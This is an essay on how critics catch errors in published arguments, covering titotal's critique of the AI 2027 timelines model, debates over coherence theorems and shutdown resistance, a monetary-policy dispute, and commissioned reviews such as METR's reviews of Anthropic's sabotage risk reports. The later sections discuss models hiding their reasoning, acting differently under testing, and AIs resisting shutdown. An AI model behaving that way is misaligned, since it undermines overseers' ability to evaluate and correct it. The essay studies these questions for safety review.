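LessWrong tries to correct hasty first impressions with a yearly review. Each December since 2019, members have nominated posts from the previous calendar year, written reviews of them and voted on which have held up. Each voter has a limited number of points, and strong votes use up disproportionately more of them. By the time of the review, readers may know whether a prediction came true. But members nominate posts they remember, so the review will probably miss an error in an obscure post. The delay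 is also long, since on this schedule posts from 2025 become eligible only in December 2026.

In 2021 Adam Shimi, Joe Collman and Jérémy Perret tried to write something closer to referees' reports for the Alignment Forum. Shimi doubted that ordinary comments served as peer review. He said that he, like many people, tended to comment on posts close to his own research or to write down whatever ideas a post gave him. Neither requires working through the post's argument in detail. The three reviewed a few posts at length, including one by Daniel Kokotajlo on what developers could do with a trillion times more computing power, but such reviews did not become routine. A careful review takes as long to write for a forum as for a journal, and it may earn no more karma than a quick comment.

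### The AI 2027 forecast

Kokotajlo went on to lead the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. In April 2025 it published AI 2027, a month-by-month story in which AIs automate AI research during 2027 and soon far surpass human abilities. One of its research supplements forecast the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the best engineers at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. People who want to prepare for such a system have to act before they can check the forecast.

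Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic built the forecasting model. The simpler of its two methods starts from measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. An AI system's *80% time horizon* is how long a human takes to do the tasks that the system completes 80% of the time. The model started from a horizon of 15 minutes in early 2025, with a central estimate of 4.5 months for the horizon to double.

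Lifland gave a 45% chance to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The doubling times then form a geometric series, and infinitely many doublings take only

$$4.5\,(1+0.9+0.9^2+\cdots)=\frac{4.5}{1-0.9}=45 \text{ months}$$

After t months the horizon is

$$H(t)=15\text{ minutes}\times\left(1-\frac{t}{45}\right)^{-6.58}$$

where 6.58 is ln 2 divided by −ln 0.9. Ordinary exponential growth with the same starting point is very different by the end, but not at the beginning:

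| Months from start | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% faster |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 12 | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 24 | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| 36 | 64 hours | 5 work-years |
| 42 | 160 hours | 6,800 work-years |
| 45 | 260 hours | Infinite |

The model then accelerated both curves further, to allow for AIs helping with AI research.

### What titotal found

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal posted a critique almost as long as the supplement it discussed. *The practical value of flawed models*, a reader's response to the critique, mentions that titotal had been in touch with the AI 2027 authors. By his own account, the reader had looked at the code earlier and set the chance of superexponential growth to about zero because the curve seemed suspicious, but he had missed how strange it was, along with several of the other problems.

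Strangely, the starting horizon has no effect on the 45 months. An AI that could manage only 15-nanosecond tasks would reach an infinite horizon on the same day as one that could manage 15-minute tasks. *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* argued in December 2025 that how easily the horizon doubles depends on the AI's ability, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time. Under that rule, with the figures above, an AI with a one-millisecond horizon would need about three years for its first doubling and 26 years to reach 15 minutes. This adjustment is sensible, but users of the original model had to know to make it.

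The data did not show which curve was right either. METR had only 11 data points, and titotal drew six curves that arguably fitted them. Under these curves, the predicted arrival of the superhuman coder ranged from less than a year away to never. Two curves with three adjustable parameters each fitted almost equally well, but one reached infinity by 2030, when the other was still at a few months.

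The clearest mistake was in the allowance for AI assistance. Let m be the speed of AI research as a multiple of its speed without AI. The model started with m at about 1.1, and Lifland's estimate for the arrival of superhuman coders was 8.5. Halfway there, the code used

$$m=\sqrt{1.1\times 8.5}=3.06$$

When titotal ran the calculation backwards, m fell below one, as if AI tools had slowed research down before anybody found them useful. The model also implied that progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022, although Jurkovic had estimated an effect of 3% to 30%. Lifland had meant to interpolate the gain from using AI, m − 1, which gives

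$$m=1+\sqrt{0.1\times 7.5}=1.87$$

This was a calculation error, and a physicist with no special knowledge of AI could find signs of it by checking the model against the past.

Another problem was a graph presented as AI 2027's prediction. Its caption said that each doubling of the horizon got 15% easier, while the model used 10%, and titotal noticed that the curve matched neither figure. Lifland confirmed that the curve had not come from the model. Months later, the AI 2027 team found a further bug, which had made each doubling of the *logarithm* of the horizon 15% easier.

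In the model's second method, the supplement fitted a curve to scores on the RE-Bench benchmark, but the simulation used the forecasters' own guesses instead. Here titotal also wrongly accused the forecasters of leaving those guesses out of the write-up. The guesses were in a table in another section, and titotal apologised and corrected the post.

### What the authors changed

Lifland and Kokotajlo first replied in a comment under the critique. They thanked titotal, offered a $500 reward for finding the mistakes, and wrote that the critique would not move their overall median much. Lifland later edited the comment to say that it plausibly would.

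According to the December response, fixing the interpolation bug alone delays the median date for superhuman coders by nine months. Titotal's points, those of another critic, Peter Johnson, and some small fixes by the authors together moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029, using Lifland's estimates. The chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The authors also added a warning that the forecast relies heavily on intuitive judgement, and withdrew their argument that shrinking delays between finishing and releasing models were evidence of accelerating progress. If companies now release models sooner after finishing them, release dates make progress look faster than it is.

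They kept superexponential growth in the forecast and now thought they should have given it more than a 45% chance. They argue that an AI better than humans at tasks of every length would by definition have an infinite horizon, which exponential growth never reaches. They also think that long tasks depend mostly on general skills such as planning and noticing mistakes, so an AI that can handle a thousand-year project is close to handling a two-thousand-year one. titotal objected that the curve would take an AI from a thousand work-years to ten thousand in about five weeks, with no obvious source for such a jump. People also use "horizon" to mean either the time a human needs for a task or the task's intrinsic difficulty, and the argument from infinity works much better for the first meaning.

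The group then replaced the model. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) has a median-parameter date of December 2031 for superhuman coders, compared with January 2027 for the superexponential version of the old model. About two of the five years come from a smaller speed-up from AI assistance, and the bug explains only part of that. While rebuilding the model, the forecasters discovered that the old one relied on a premise they hadn't noticed, that software improvements don't get harder to find. titotal's long critique did not mention this premise, although titotal had examined the part of the model that depended on it.

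The dispute has since affected which evidence AI Futures Project relies on. In a 2026 update, the group wrote that the time-horizon method has "huge weaknesses", partly because people disagree so strongly about superexponential growth. The group now gives most weight to estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers' work. The original argument continues, and AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview with Lifland, has a chapter on infinite time horizons.

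### What time has tested

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) estimated that overall progress in 2025 went at about 65% of the predicted pace, and the group's later update put the figure at 70% to 90%. Progress in coding horizons was 0.66 times the pace of the faulty graph, but 1.04 times that of a central run of the actual model, chosen from the runs in which superhuman coders arrive in March 2027. So the graph had made the group's forecast look worse than it was, although readers who knew only that titotal had discredited the graph might have expected the opposite.

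The match is little evidence for or against superexponential growth, however, because after a year the two curves in the table are only about 20 minutes apart, which is small compared with the uncertainty in the measurements. titotal had left open the possibility that the fast growth of 2024 and 2025 was a blip, which now looks less likely. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that newer models continued the fast trend, and the forecasters cut their estimates of the doubling time to 4 or 4.5 months. These results fit a faster exponential as well as they fit superexponential growth.

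In the same update, Kokotajlo moved his median for a similar milestone, full automation of coding, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Correcting the errors had made the forecast later and new evidence then made it earlier, so a roughly correct date would not show that the original argument was sound.

### Should a journal have checked it first?

The economist Tyler Cowen thought the episode vindicated his view that "AI doom talk needs traditional peer review and formal modeling". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, "This is the peer! This is the review!" He thought the substance of titotal's critique was excellent, though he disliked its use of the word "bad". He saw the authors' response as evidence that the system worked.

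One of his readers objected that peer review comes before publication for a good reason. Most people who will ever read AI 2027 read it before anybody had corrected it. Nearly a million people visited the website in the first few weeks, and few of them probably returned to read criticism of an interpolation formula.

Referees could easily have missed the bug. AI 2027's authors said that hundreds of people had reviewed the text before publication, but far fewer seem to have examined the timelines model. Referees for the *BMJ* missed at least two thirds of planted errors, and those errors were visible in the text, whereas titotal had to run the code in reverse to find this one. A good referee would have been more likely to question the choice of curve or insist on a clear statement of which numbers were guesses. An editor could also have made the authors respond to criticism before publication,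 whereas they took six months to answer titotal in full.

A forecast about 2027 loses much of its value if it spends a year in review at a journal, but the authors could have spent a month paying people to look for errors in the code before they launched the website. Cowen is right that some of this criticism should have come earlier, though as Mowshowitz says, a journal isn't the only way to get it.

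### Theorems about rational agents

In a much older argument on the same forum, Eliezer Yudkowsky and others claimed that a capable agent, such as an advanced AI, will behave as if it maximises expected utility, which means giving each outcome a number and choosing the action with the highest average. They cited "coherence theorems" to argue that an agent that doesn't behave this way would accept a series of trades that is certain to leave it worse off. This matters for safety because an AI that maximises almost any goal has a reason to resist being switched off.

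In February 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley answered with a post called "There are no coherence theorems". The best-known theorems that people cited assume that the agent's preferences are *complete*, meaning that for any two options, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent. The theorems show that an agent whose preferences meet this and several other conditions acts like a maximiser, but not that an agent with incomplete preferences must suffer a sure loss. Writers who left out the completeness condition were relying on an unstated assumption.

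Thornley's counterexample uses three options: A is a week in the mountains with $50 to spend, A⁻ is the same week without the $50, and B is a week by the sea. The agent prefers A to A⁻, but has no preference between either of them and B. This differs from indifference, because an agent that valued A and B exactly equally would prefer B to A⁻.

Such an agent can avoid being exploited if it never chooses an option worse than one it has already turned down. Without this rule, it may swap A for B, since it has no preference between them, and then swap B for A⁻, which leaves it with the same holiday it started with and $50 less. An agent that follows the rule refuses A⁻ after giving up A and keeps B, so it never takes a sure loss even though its preferences are still incomplete.

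The example refutes the claim that *every* agent with incomplete preferences must accept sure losses. It doesn't show that capable AIs will follow the rule, or that training will produce agents that do. John Wentworth and David Lorell raised a stronger objection in the post "Why Not Subagents?" later in 2023. They described an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee whose members must all consent to a trade.

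A simplified version of their argument goes like this. One possible offer gives the first member 10 points and costs the second 1, and another does the reverse. The committee would refuse each offer when it arrived. But if the two offers are equally likely, both members would do better by agreeing in advance to accept whichever comes, since each can expect

$$\tfrac12\times 10-\tfrac12\times 1=4.5$$

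points. By making enough agreements of this kind, the committee would come to act like a maximiser.

This is a reason to expect some agents to complete their preferences, but it differs from the original claim, because an agent that refuses both offers misses a favourable gamble rather than suffering a sure loss. Sami Petersen also posted a formal treatment in 2023, in which an agent with incomplete preferences avoids exploitation and, under stated conditions, doesn't end up completing them. No theorem about preferences can settle whether real AIs will make such agreements, because that depends on how developers train them.

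The objection was not new. The economist Robert Aumann had published a utility theory without completeness in 1962, and Wentworth had discussed agents with incomplete preferences on LessWrong in 2019. Some forum members therefore knew about the gap years before Thornley's post, much as Bohr and Heisenberg knew about the weak point in von Neumann's proof. Thornley stated the objection as a direct challenge, which made it harder to overlook.

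The criticism changed later work. Thornley developed it into a proposal for AIs that lack preferences between being shut down at different times, so that they would not sacrifice anything to avoid shutdown, and he and others have since trained simple agents on this principle. People who still expect AIs to become maximisers can argue that training pushes them that way, or point to gains like those in the committee example. They may be right, but experiments could provide evidence about those claims, and readers can no longer treat the conclusion as a mathematical certainty.

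### Low interest rates and deflation

Both critics had found real faults. It is less clear whether economics bloggers did so in August 2010, when they attacked a speech by Narayana Kocherlakota, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. He had said that keeping the Federal Reserve's interest rate near zero for too long would lead to deflation, a sustained fall in prices. Most economists believed that low rates raise inflation.

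Kocherlakota called his reasoning "simple arithmetic". The *Fisher equation* states that

$$i=r+\pi^e$$

where i is the ordinary interest rate, r is the real rate, after allowing for inflation, and πᵉ is expected inflation. In the long run, most economists think, monetary policy can't affect r. Suppose that r is 1% and the central bank holds i at 0.25%. Then expected inflation must be −0.75%, and in the long run actual inflation must match it.

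Within days, bloggers including Nick Rowe and Andy Harless accused Kocherlakota of reversing cause and effect. Low interest rates and deflation occur together, as in Japan, but the usual explanation is that central banks cut rates because inflation is low. If a central bank holds the rate too low, people borrow and spend more, inflation rises, the real rate falls further and the economy moves away from the point he had calculated. Several critics treated this as a mistake an undergraduate should not make. The economist Stephen Williamson defended him on his own blog.

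A small model shows what the two sides needed to assume. Suppose that spending rises when the real rate is below 1%, and that extra spending pushes inflation above what people expected. With suitable numbers,

$$\pi+0.75=1.5\,(\pi^e+0.75)$$

where inflation is in per cent. If inflation starts at 1%, what happens next depends on how people form their expectations:

| Period | People expect last period's inflation | People correctly foresee next period's inflation |
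|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.9% | 0.4% |
| 2 | 3.2% | 0.0% |
| 3 | 5.2% | −0.2% |

The bloggers' story is in the middle column, where inflation runs away. In the right-hand column it falls towards −0.75%, as Kocherlakota said. (The equation with foresight does not determine where inflation starts, which is one of the main objections to using it this way.)

Over the next decade several economists developed the second possibility, now known as the neo-Fisherian view. Stephanie Schmitt-Grohé and Martín Uribe described models in which a central bank could escape persistently low inflation by *raising* its interest rate. John Cochrane argued that inflation had stayed stable during years of near-zero rates, although the model in the middle column predicts it should have spiralled up or down. But Mariana García-Schmidt and Michael Woodford showed in 2019 that the paradoxical result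 depends on people having perfect foresight. When people reason about the future through only a limited number of steps, a promise to keep rates low raises inflation, as the bloggers had said.

The Federal Reserve kept its interest rate near zero until December 2015, and prices rose by about 1.5% a year on average. This doesn't refute the Fisher equation, because the real rate was about −1.4%, not the 1% in Kocherlakota's example. He might say that the long run had not arrived, and a reader in 2010 could not have known when it would. By 2012 he had changed his position and was calling for the Federal Reserve to keep rates low for years, though it's hard to tell whether the bloggers influenced him.

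The bloggers were right that the arithmetic doesn't show that low rates *cause* deflation. Kocherlakota also needed the premise that the economy would settle at the long-run relation if the bank held its rate fixed, and he hadn't defended it. But the charge that he had made an elementary blunder was at least partly wrong, because competent economists later built consistent models in which the premise holds. A critic can be sure that a step is missing without knowing whether anyone can supply it. Somebody who has to use the argument is also helped more by "this works only if people foresee future inflation" than by "this is a student's mistake", because they then know what to find out next.

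### Popularity and shared assumptions

People often complain that forum members check what is popular and overlook errors in whatever they already believe. The response to AI 2027 gives the first complaint some support. At first titotal meant to ignore it and wait for its predictions to fail, and examined the model only because the story kept spreading, including through a video with millions of views. Mowshowitz concluded that authors who want peer review should earn it with views. Choosing what to review by popularity may be tolerable for public forecasts, since the most-read arguments probably influence the most people. It does little for an obscure safety argument that one company or government department relies on.

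The evidence is mixed on whether shared beliefs keep forums from catching errors. LessWrong's members upvoted titotal's critique even though it attacked a project that many of them admired. When Mowshowitz wrote about it, it had 273 karma there and 213 on the Effective Altruism Forum, more than any single post by Mowshowitz had earned on either site. But the coherence argument circulated for years among people who could have found the gap in it, and some of them had found it. A physicist and a philosopher finally pressed these objections, bringing different standards of proof from their own fields. Schwarz, who objected to functional decision theory, was also an outsider. Open entry seems to matter most because it lets in critics like these.

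Quick agreement among critics is weaker evidence when they all rely on the same model. Bloggers who had learned the same textbook model could all spot that Kocherlakota had departed from it, but ten such bloggers agreeing is little better evidence that the model is right than one blogger's opinion. The Usenet readers who exposed the Bogdanovs did not have this problem, because the work was plainly nonsense whatever theory a reader held. The same was true of the interpolation bug in AI 2027. Once titotal had run the calculation backwards, readers could check the result whatever they thought about the future of AI.

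## Commissioned red-team reviews

Journals and forums mostly depend on critics who turn up by themselves, and an obscure safety argument may attract none. Whoever has to rely on the argument can instead commission a *red-team review*, which means asking chosen people to find out what is wrong with it. (In military exercises, the red team plays the enemy. AI companies also use "red teaming" for attempts to make a model misbehave, but here the target is an argument.)

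A red team's job is to keep looking for faults, even after it finds a fatal one. A referee can stop at one fatal flaw, because the referee is advising an editor on whether to publish the paper, and also has to consider whether it is original and interesting. The sponsor chooses the red team's members and usually pays them, so unlike volunteers such as titotal, they can get access to unpublished data and to the people who wrote the argument.

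### One team for safety and one against

In 2000, during the dispute over the RHIC collider, Kent suggested that one team should make the case for safety and another should try to find flaws in it. He credited the idea to the physicist Francesco Calogero and understood that people who analyse the risks of large disasters often work this way.

Kent's reason for assigning the roles was that habits that save effort in ordinary research are bad for this job. Physicists often drop a hypothesis that has a 1% chance of being right, and they rarely take seriously a scenario that needs two or three such hypotheses. But three independent hypotheses with a 1% chance each have a one in a million chance of all being true, and Kent thought even that chance of error was alarmingly high when the result could be a global catastrophe. So someone needs the explicit task of pursuing possibilities that a sensible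 physicist would ignore.

Ord and colleagues recommend the same division of labour. Both proposals need a third party to judge the exchange if they are to work well, since the safety team will tend to think it has answered every objection and the critics will tend to disagree. RHIC had no such arrangement, and Kent took on the critics' role without being asked.

### Twelve reviewers for one grant

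In 2016 the funder Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving) was deciding how much money to give the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares worked. MIRI was doing mathematics that it hoped would eventually help make advanced AI safe, but nobody could test whether it would. Open Philanthropy found the work hard to assess, so it asked MIRI for five of its best recent results and recruited twelve reviewers: four of its own technical advisers, seven computer science professors and a graduate student. A programme officer, Daniel Dewey, also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research.

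The outsiders judged the novelty, quality and difficulty of the results, and the advisers focused on whether the results mattered for AI risk. This was broader than fault-finding, but it produced a detailed public record of criticism because Open Philanthropy published nine of the reviews, covering three papers.

The clearest errors were in a paper on predicting the results of long computations, which become known only after longer and longer delays. In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), an outside reviewer lists gaps in the proof of a lemma that the main theorem depends on. One step applied a bound that holds for a fixed threshold to a random one, which isn't valid. For example, the chance of getting more than 60 heads in 100 coin tosses is about 2%. But if the threshold is "one fewer than the number of heads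 that came up", the chance of exceeding it is 100%. The reviewer suggested a way to fix this step and suspected that the whole proof could be repaired "with considerable effort".

Soares, who was then MIRI's executive director, had written down his predictions before the reviews. He expected most outsiders to find this paper mediocre or bad, but said he would be "quite surprised" if anyone called the result incorrect. Afterwards Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, agreed that the proof was "a bit lax". His colleague Jessica Taylor posted clarifications of two of the disputed steps, and MIRI added them to the preprint. (His reply doesn't mention the random threshold.)

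The paper's other outside reviewer complained of hand-waving but did not identify these gaps. The two reviewers also disagreed where one might expect experts to agree. One thought nobody else had considered unbounded delays, while the other cited two earlier works that allowed them. One said a competent graduate student could derive the main results in a day or two, while the other thought an expert would need a couple of weeks, plus a month or two to write out a correct proof. Even the reviewer who had found the gaps asked why the paper didn't use a standard forecasting method, and Soares answered that it contained an example designed to make that method fail.

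Most of the criticism was about relevance. Another of the papers describes a way for a computer to assign probabilities to mathematical statements, such as a claim about the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of pi, so that the probabilities gradually come to fit together. One adviser objected that the guarantees concern only what happens eventually. A system could satisfy them and still, at the moment when it has to act, be certain of something that it hasn't proved. An outside reviewer pointed out that the algorithm's running time is doubly exponential. If it grows like

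$$2^{2^n}$$

for example, it exceeds 10³⁰⁰ steps when n is only 10. Soares replied that MIRI wanted a theory and not a practical algorithm. The existing theories of ideal reasoning describe methods that no computer could carry out at all, so he regarded a method that a computer could carry out in principle as progress.

He traced the disagreement to two premises. He thought it would be much harder to make advanced AI safe without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and he had more hope that basic research could influence which kind of AI people build first. No reviewer could settle these contested premises by checking the proofs.

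Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and, more tentatively, that its research had little potential to reduce the risk compared with other work Open Philanthropy might fund. It compared the research it reviewed to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. It had considered giving MIRI about $1.5 million a year for two years, but gave $500,000. The criticism therefore influenced a real decision, unlike Kent's criticism of RHIC.

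A year later, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year. Open Philanthropy (2017) attributes the increase largely to one very positive review of MIRI's work on "logical induction" by an outstanding machine learning researcher, and partly to less concern about what a large grant would signal. Its advisers as a group were still sceptical. MIRI had presented the logical induction result in person to two of the 2016 reviewers, but no outside reviewer saw it, because MIRI had not written it up and had asked the funder to keep it confidential. Soares also said that the papers on probability and prediction, which the reviewers had judged one at a time, were interesting mainly in combination, since attempts to combine them had led to logical induction. The reviewers found real faults in what they read, but the overall verdict depended heavily on what the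 funder and MIRI had chosen to show them.

### Twelve reviewers for one argument

Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews of *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021), a report by one of its own analysts. Carlsmith breaks the case for worrying about AI into six premises and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. Twelve reviewers let Open Philanthropy publish their comments, and most gave their own probabilities. The table shows Carlsmith's probabilities alongside those of Kokotajlo, who was among the most worried, and of Ben Garfinkel and David Thorstad, who were much less worried.

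| Premise | Carlsmith | Kokotajlo | Garfinkel | Thorstad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2070, people can affordably build highly capable AIs that make plans and understand power | 65% | 77% | 30% | 75% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 90% | 80% | 20% |
| Building ones that don't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 75% | 15% | 0.1% |
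| Some of them seek power and do great damage (say, over $1 trillion) | 65% | 90% | 50% | 30% |
| This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 95% | 30% | 0.5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 98% | 75% | 98% |
| **All six** | **5%** | **65%** | **0.4%** | **0.00002%** |

Carlsmith's total is simply the product of his six numbers:

$$0.65\times0.80\times0.40\times0.65\times0.40\times0.95\approx0.05$$

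The twelve overall estimates ranged from Thorstad's 0.00002% to Soares's figure of more than 77%, almost four million times higher. The median was just under 3%.

A range that wide is of very little use to a decision maker on its own. The breakdown is more useful because it shows where the reviewers disagree. Thorstad and Kokotajlo gave almost the same probabilities for the first and last premises. The third and fifth premises account for most of the gap between them, a factor of over 140,000. Thorstad wanted a better argument that AIs would have reasons to seek power, and he doubted that any loss of human power would be permanent. Another sceptic, the philosopher David Wallace, suspected that people couldn't build such AIs without understanding what motivates them. Several reviewers expected smaller accidents to warn people in time, but Kokotajlo saw many ways those warnings might not come.

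Some reviewers objected to the method of multiplying probabilities. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares agreed that the risk is at least 5% but called that number "much too low". He and Kokotajlo worried that splitting a claim into many stages makes people underestimate its probability. If the right probability for each of six premises is 95%, the total is 74%, but a forecaster who is reluctant to sound so sure and gives each premise 85% gets 38%. Kokotajlo's own answers illustrate the problem, since they multiply to 44% but he gave 65% for the whole claim.

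Lifland added that the premises miss some routes to disaster, such as people using AIs that don't look attractive to use. If he is right, the argument contains a model error, at least when readers take the 5% as the total risk from AI. Carlsmith, however, wrote that he was estimating the risk of one specific kind of catastrophe, and he included an appendix on the problems of multi-step arguments.

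In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate from about 5% to more than 10%. His note on the change doesn't mention the reviewers, and they are unlikely to have prompted it, since the ten reviews published by then had a median estimate of 2%. The following year, 21 forecasters with strong track records also reviewed the report and put the risk at 1%. Carlsmith changed his mind only somewhat, because few of their written arguments persuaded him and he wasn't sure how much to trust their numbers alone.

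That is weak uptake compared with the MIRI review, but the reviewers had mostly given different answers to questions where the evidence was thin, rather than finding mistakes that Carlsmith had to correct.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

An AI developer knows things about its models that outsiders don't, so a red team reviewing its safety argument needs inside access. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic assessed its own models, including Claude Opus 4. It concluded that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk of the models acting on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic described the report as practice for obligations it might have in future, and published it with an internal review and an external review by METR.

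METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) sets out the terms of its review. METR saw the unredacted drafts and the internal review, and could question Anthropic's staff in writing and on calls. In return, it signed a non-disclosure agreement and let Anthropic read its review before publication. METR understood that Anthropic would check the review for confidential information, not vet its conclusions, and reported that Anthropic changed nothing. The process took about ten weeks, from 20 August to 28 October 2025.

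METR agreed that the risk was low but disputed several steps in the argument:

- **Vague scope.** Anthropic claimed that the model could not reliably conceal its reasoning on complex tasks. METR thought that the claim needed a clear statement of which tasks counted as complex, because it did not hold for simple ones.
- **Irrelevant evidence.** Anthropic cited the model's vulnerability to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that the model reads, as a sign that its abilities were limited. METR saw little connection between the two.
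- **Overstated tests.** Anthropic relied heavily on tests of how the model behaves. METR thought that they might be less informative than claimed if the model behaves differently when it is being tested.
- **Missing support.** Anthropic considered nine routes to catastrophe. For two in particular, it had not explained how it judged the difficulty of the harmful actions involved.

The most concrete discovery came from a follow-up question. METR had asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that training had not put pressure on the model's written step-by-step reasoning. Such pressure could make the reasoning less reliable as evidence about the model. Anthropic first answered that the pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that it might not have been negligible and revised parts of the report. No volunteer critic could have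 caught this, because Anthropic's original answer was never public.

An earlier version of METR's review listed 23 issues, six of them significant. The final version listed 12, three of them significant. Some of the 12 were new, so Anthropic had dealt with more than 11 of the original 23. METR classed none of the final issues as critical, its term for a problem likely to change the conclusion.

METR had more trouble checking whether Anthropic's answers were true. It could not verify the estimates of how much computation had gone into the models, and by the time it published, it had interviewed only one employee to look for discrepancies. It noticed no substantial ones, but a single interview is weak evidence that there were none. A red team that depends on its sponsor for facts is better at finding bad reasoning than false information.

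METR (2026) then reviewed Anthropic's report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. It published separate reviews of the 11 February and 3 March versions and recommended the first review, which assesses the argument as Anthropic originally submitted it. Anthropic gave METR five passages that the public version leaves out and answered more than two dozen of its questions. The main dispute was again about the behavioural tests. METR had noticed some minor misbehaviour that the tests missed and suspected there might be more.

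METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was very low but not negligible. It said it was more confident because people had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. That was sensible, but METR had this evidence only because Anthropic had already released the model. A red team reporting before the release would have had only the argument, with its weak steps. A few weeks without a major incident also can't show that a catastrophe is rare enough, for much the same reason that the Moon's survival couldn't show that RHIC was safe.

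In May, METR (2026) published original and updated reviews of another Anthropic argument, about the risks of AI systems that automate research and development. Reviewers doing such work have also gained somewhat more independence. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a separate pilot with several companies, which had no right to approve what METR published. But METR says it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability.

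### Prizes and paid error hunts

A sponsor can also invite criticism from anyone and pay only for the best entries. In 2022 a contest on the Effective Altruism Forum, a sister site to LessWrong for people who try to do as much good as possible, offered prizes for criticism of effective altruism's ideas and institutions. It received 341 entries and awarded $120,000 to 31 of them, about $350 per entry received. Jennifer Lin won one of the larger prizes for a review of "biological anchors", an influential forecast of when transformative AI will arrive, which had also come from Open Philanthropy.

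A contest like this pays for the best essays rather than a thorough review of any one argument. Contestants chose their own targets, so an argument that none of them picked got no scrutiny, as on a forum without prizes. Most entrants were paid nothing. If each entry took ten hours, the prizes averaged about $35 an hour across all entries, far less than many experts could earn elsewhere.

In 2020, the psychologist Daniël Lakens and colleagues ran the Red Team Challenge on a single psychology project. They paid five scientists $200 each to look for errors in its draft paper, data and code, and promised a donation to charity for every critical problem. The five reported just over 100 problems, and a neutral arbiter judged 18 of them critical. The fees came to about $55 per critical problem, not counting the donations or the arbiter's time. The other reports weren't all wrong, since a correct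 report could be minor or a duplicate, but someone still had to read them.

Malte Elson and colleagues at the University of Bern apply the idea to published work in the ERROR programme, which began in 2024. It pays reviewers up to 1,000 Swiss francs to check an influential paper, plus a bonus that rises with the seriousness of the errors they find. The original plan was to check about 100 papers over four years for 250,000 francs. The first published review, by the neuroscientist Russell Poldrack, found only minor errors. But ERROR asks authors for permission and for their data, and researchers who suspect a serious mistake in their own paper have a reason to refuse, so the programme's results will probably make the literature look better than it is.

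The Unjournal pays experts to evaluate research that is already public, and publishes their reports and ratings without accepting or rejecting anything. It has covered papers on catastrophic risk, including a survey of expert opinion on AI safety practices. It has difficulty evaluating work quickly. In October 2025 Toby Ord, of the two-team proposal, published an essay on whether scaling up reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, will remain worthwhile. He based his numbers on charts from which companies had removed the scales. The Unjournal's *AI Safety & Governance Evaluation* (2026) records that six months later nobody had independently checked his chain of calculations, although The Unjournal thought itself well placed to do it. By then, new results had changed the evidence, and the team was asking whether it was too late for an evaluation to be useful.

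The same discussion raises a question about independence. If Ord takes part in the evaluation, he can explain what he meant and prevent false alarms, but he may also talk the evaluators out of a valid objection. METR's work with Anthropic involved the same trade-off. A sponsor can reduce the trade-off by asking critics to write down their first impressions before they speak to the authors.

### Can a sponsor buy honest criticism?

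Sponsors choose the critics, and that choice can greatly change the result. Among Carlsmith's reviewers, the three lowest estimates had a median below 0.001%, and the three highest had a median of 65%. Open Philanthropy could have assembled either panel from intelligent people who had read the whole report and gave their honest estimates.

The sponsor's choice of reviewers matters less when the reviewers find an error that others can check. Anyone with the right training can see that a random threshold doesn't belong in the MIRI proof, whoever hired the reviewer. A sponsor who wanted to hide the error would have to pick reviewers who were unlikely to find it, or keep the review private. Publishing every review and the names of everyone invited would make both harder, although some reviewers will speak frankly only in private. For instance, an academic economist who reviewed Carlsmith's report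 declined to make the review public in the same format.

A sponsor can also steer a review by choosing the question. Open Philanthropy asked MIRI mainly for work by newer staff, because it wanted to know what additional researchers might contribute and because one of its advisers, Paul Christiano, might have worked on the older results. These were good reasons, but the selection made the review a poorer guide to MIRI's research as a whole. Before METR's review began, Anthropic had defined the risk and listed the nine routes, and METR accepted that list as sufficient. A red team free to set its own scope might have started by looking for routes missing from the list.

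Critics may share the sponsor's assumptions even if nobody has steered them. Christiano had thought about the relevant problems for longer than Open Philanthropy's other advisers and was the most optimistic about MIRI's work. He may have understood it better, or he may have spent so long on the problems because he already shared some of MIRI's views. An outsider can't easily tell which. On a subject with few experts, the sponsor may have to choose between reviewers who share the assumptions and reviewers who don't understand the argument. Open Philanthropy used both kinds, which at least showed how far the reviewers' opinions differed.

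Before the 2022 contest closed, Mowshowitz made a related complaint. He thought its guidelines took the movement's basic framework for granted, so the judges would reward criticism that left the framework alone. Scott Alexander replied that sweeping criticism is comfortable to hear because nobody has to act on it, while a specific criticism can force somebody to change a number or cancel a project. Both points are plausible. A red team given only specific questions will tend to find calculation errors and miss errors in the theory, but one told only to challenge everything may produce nothing the authors can use.

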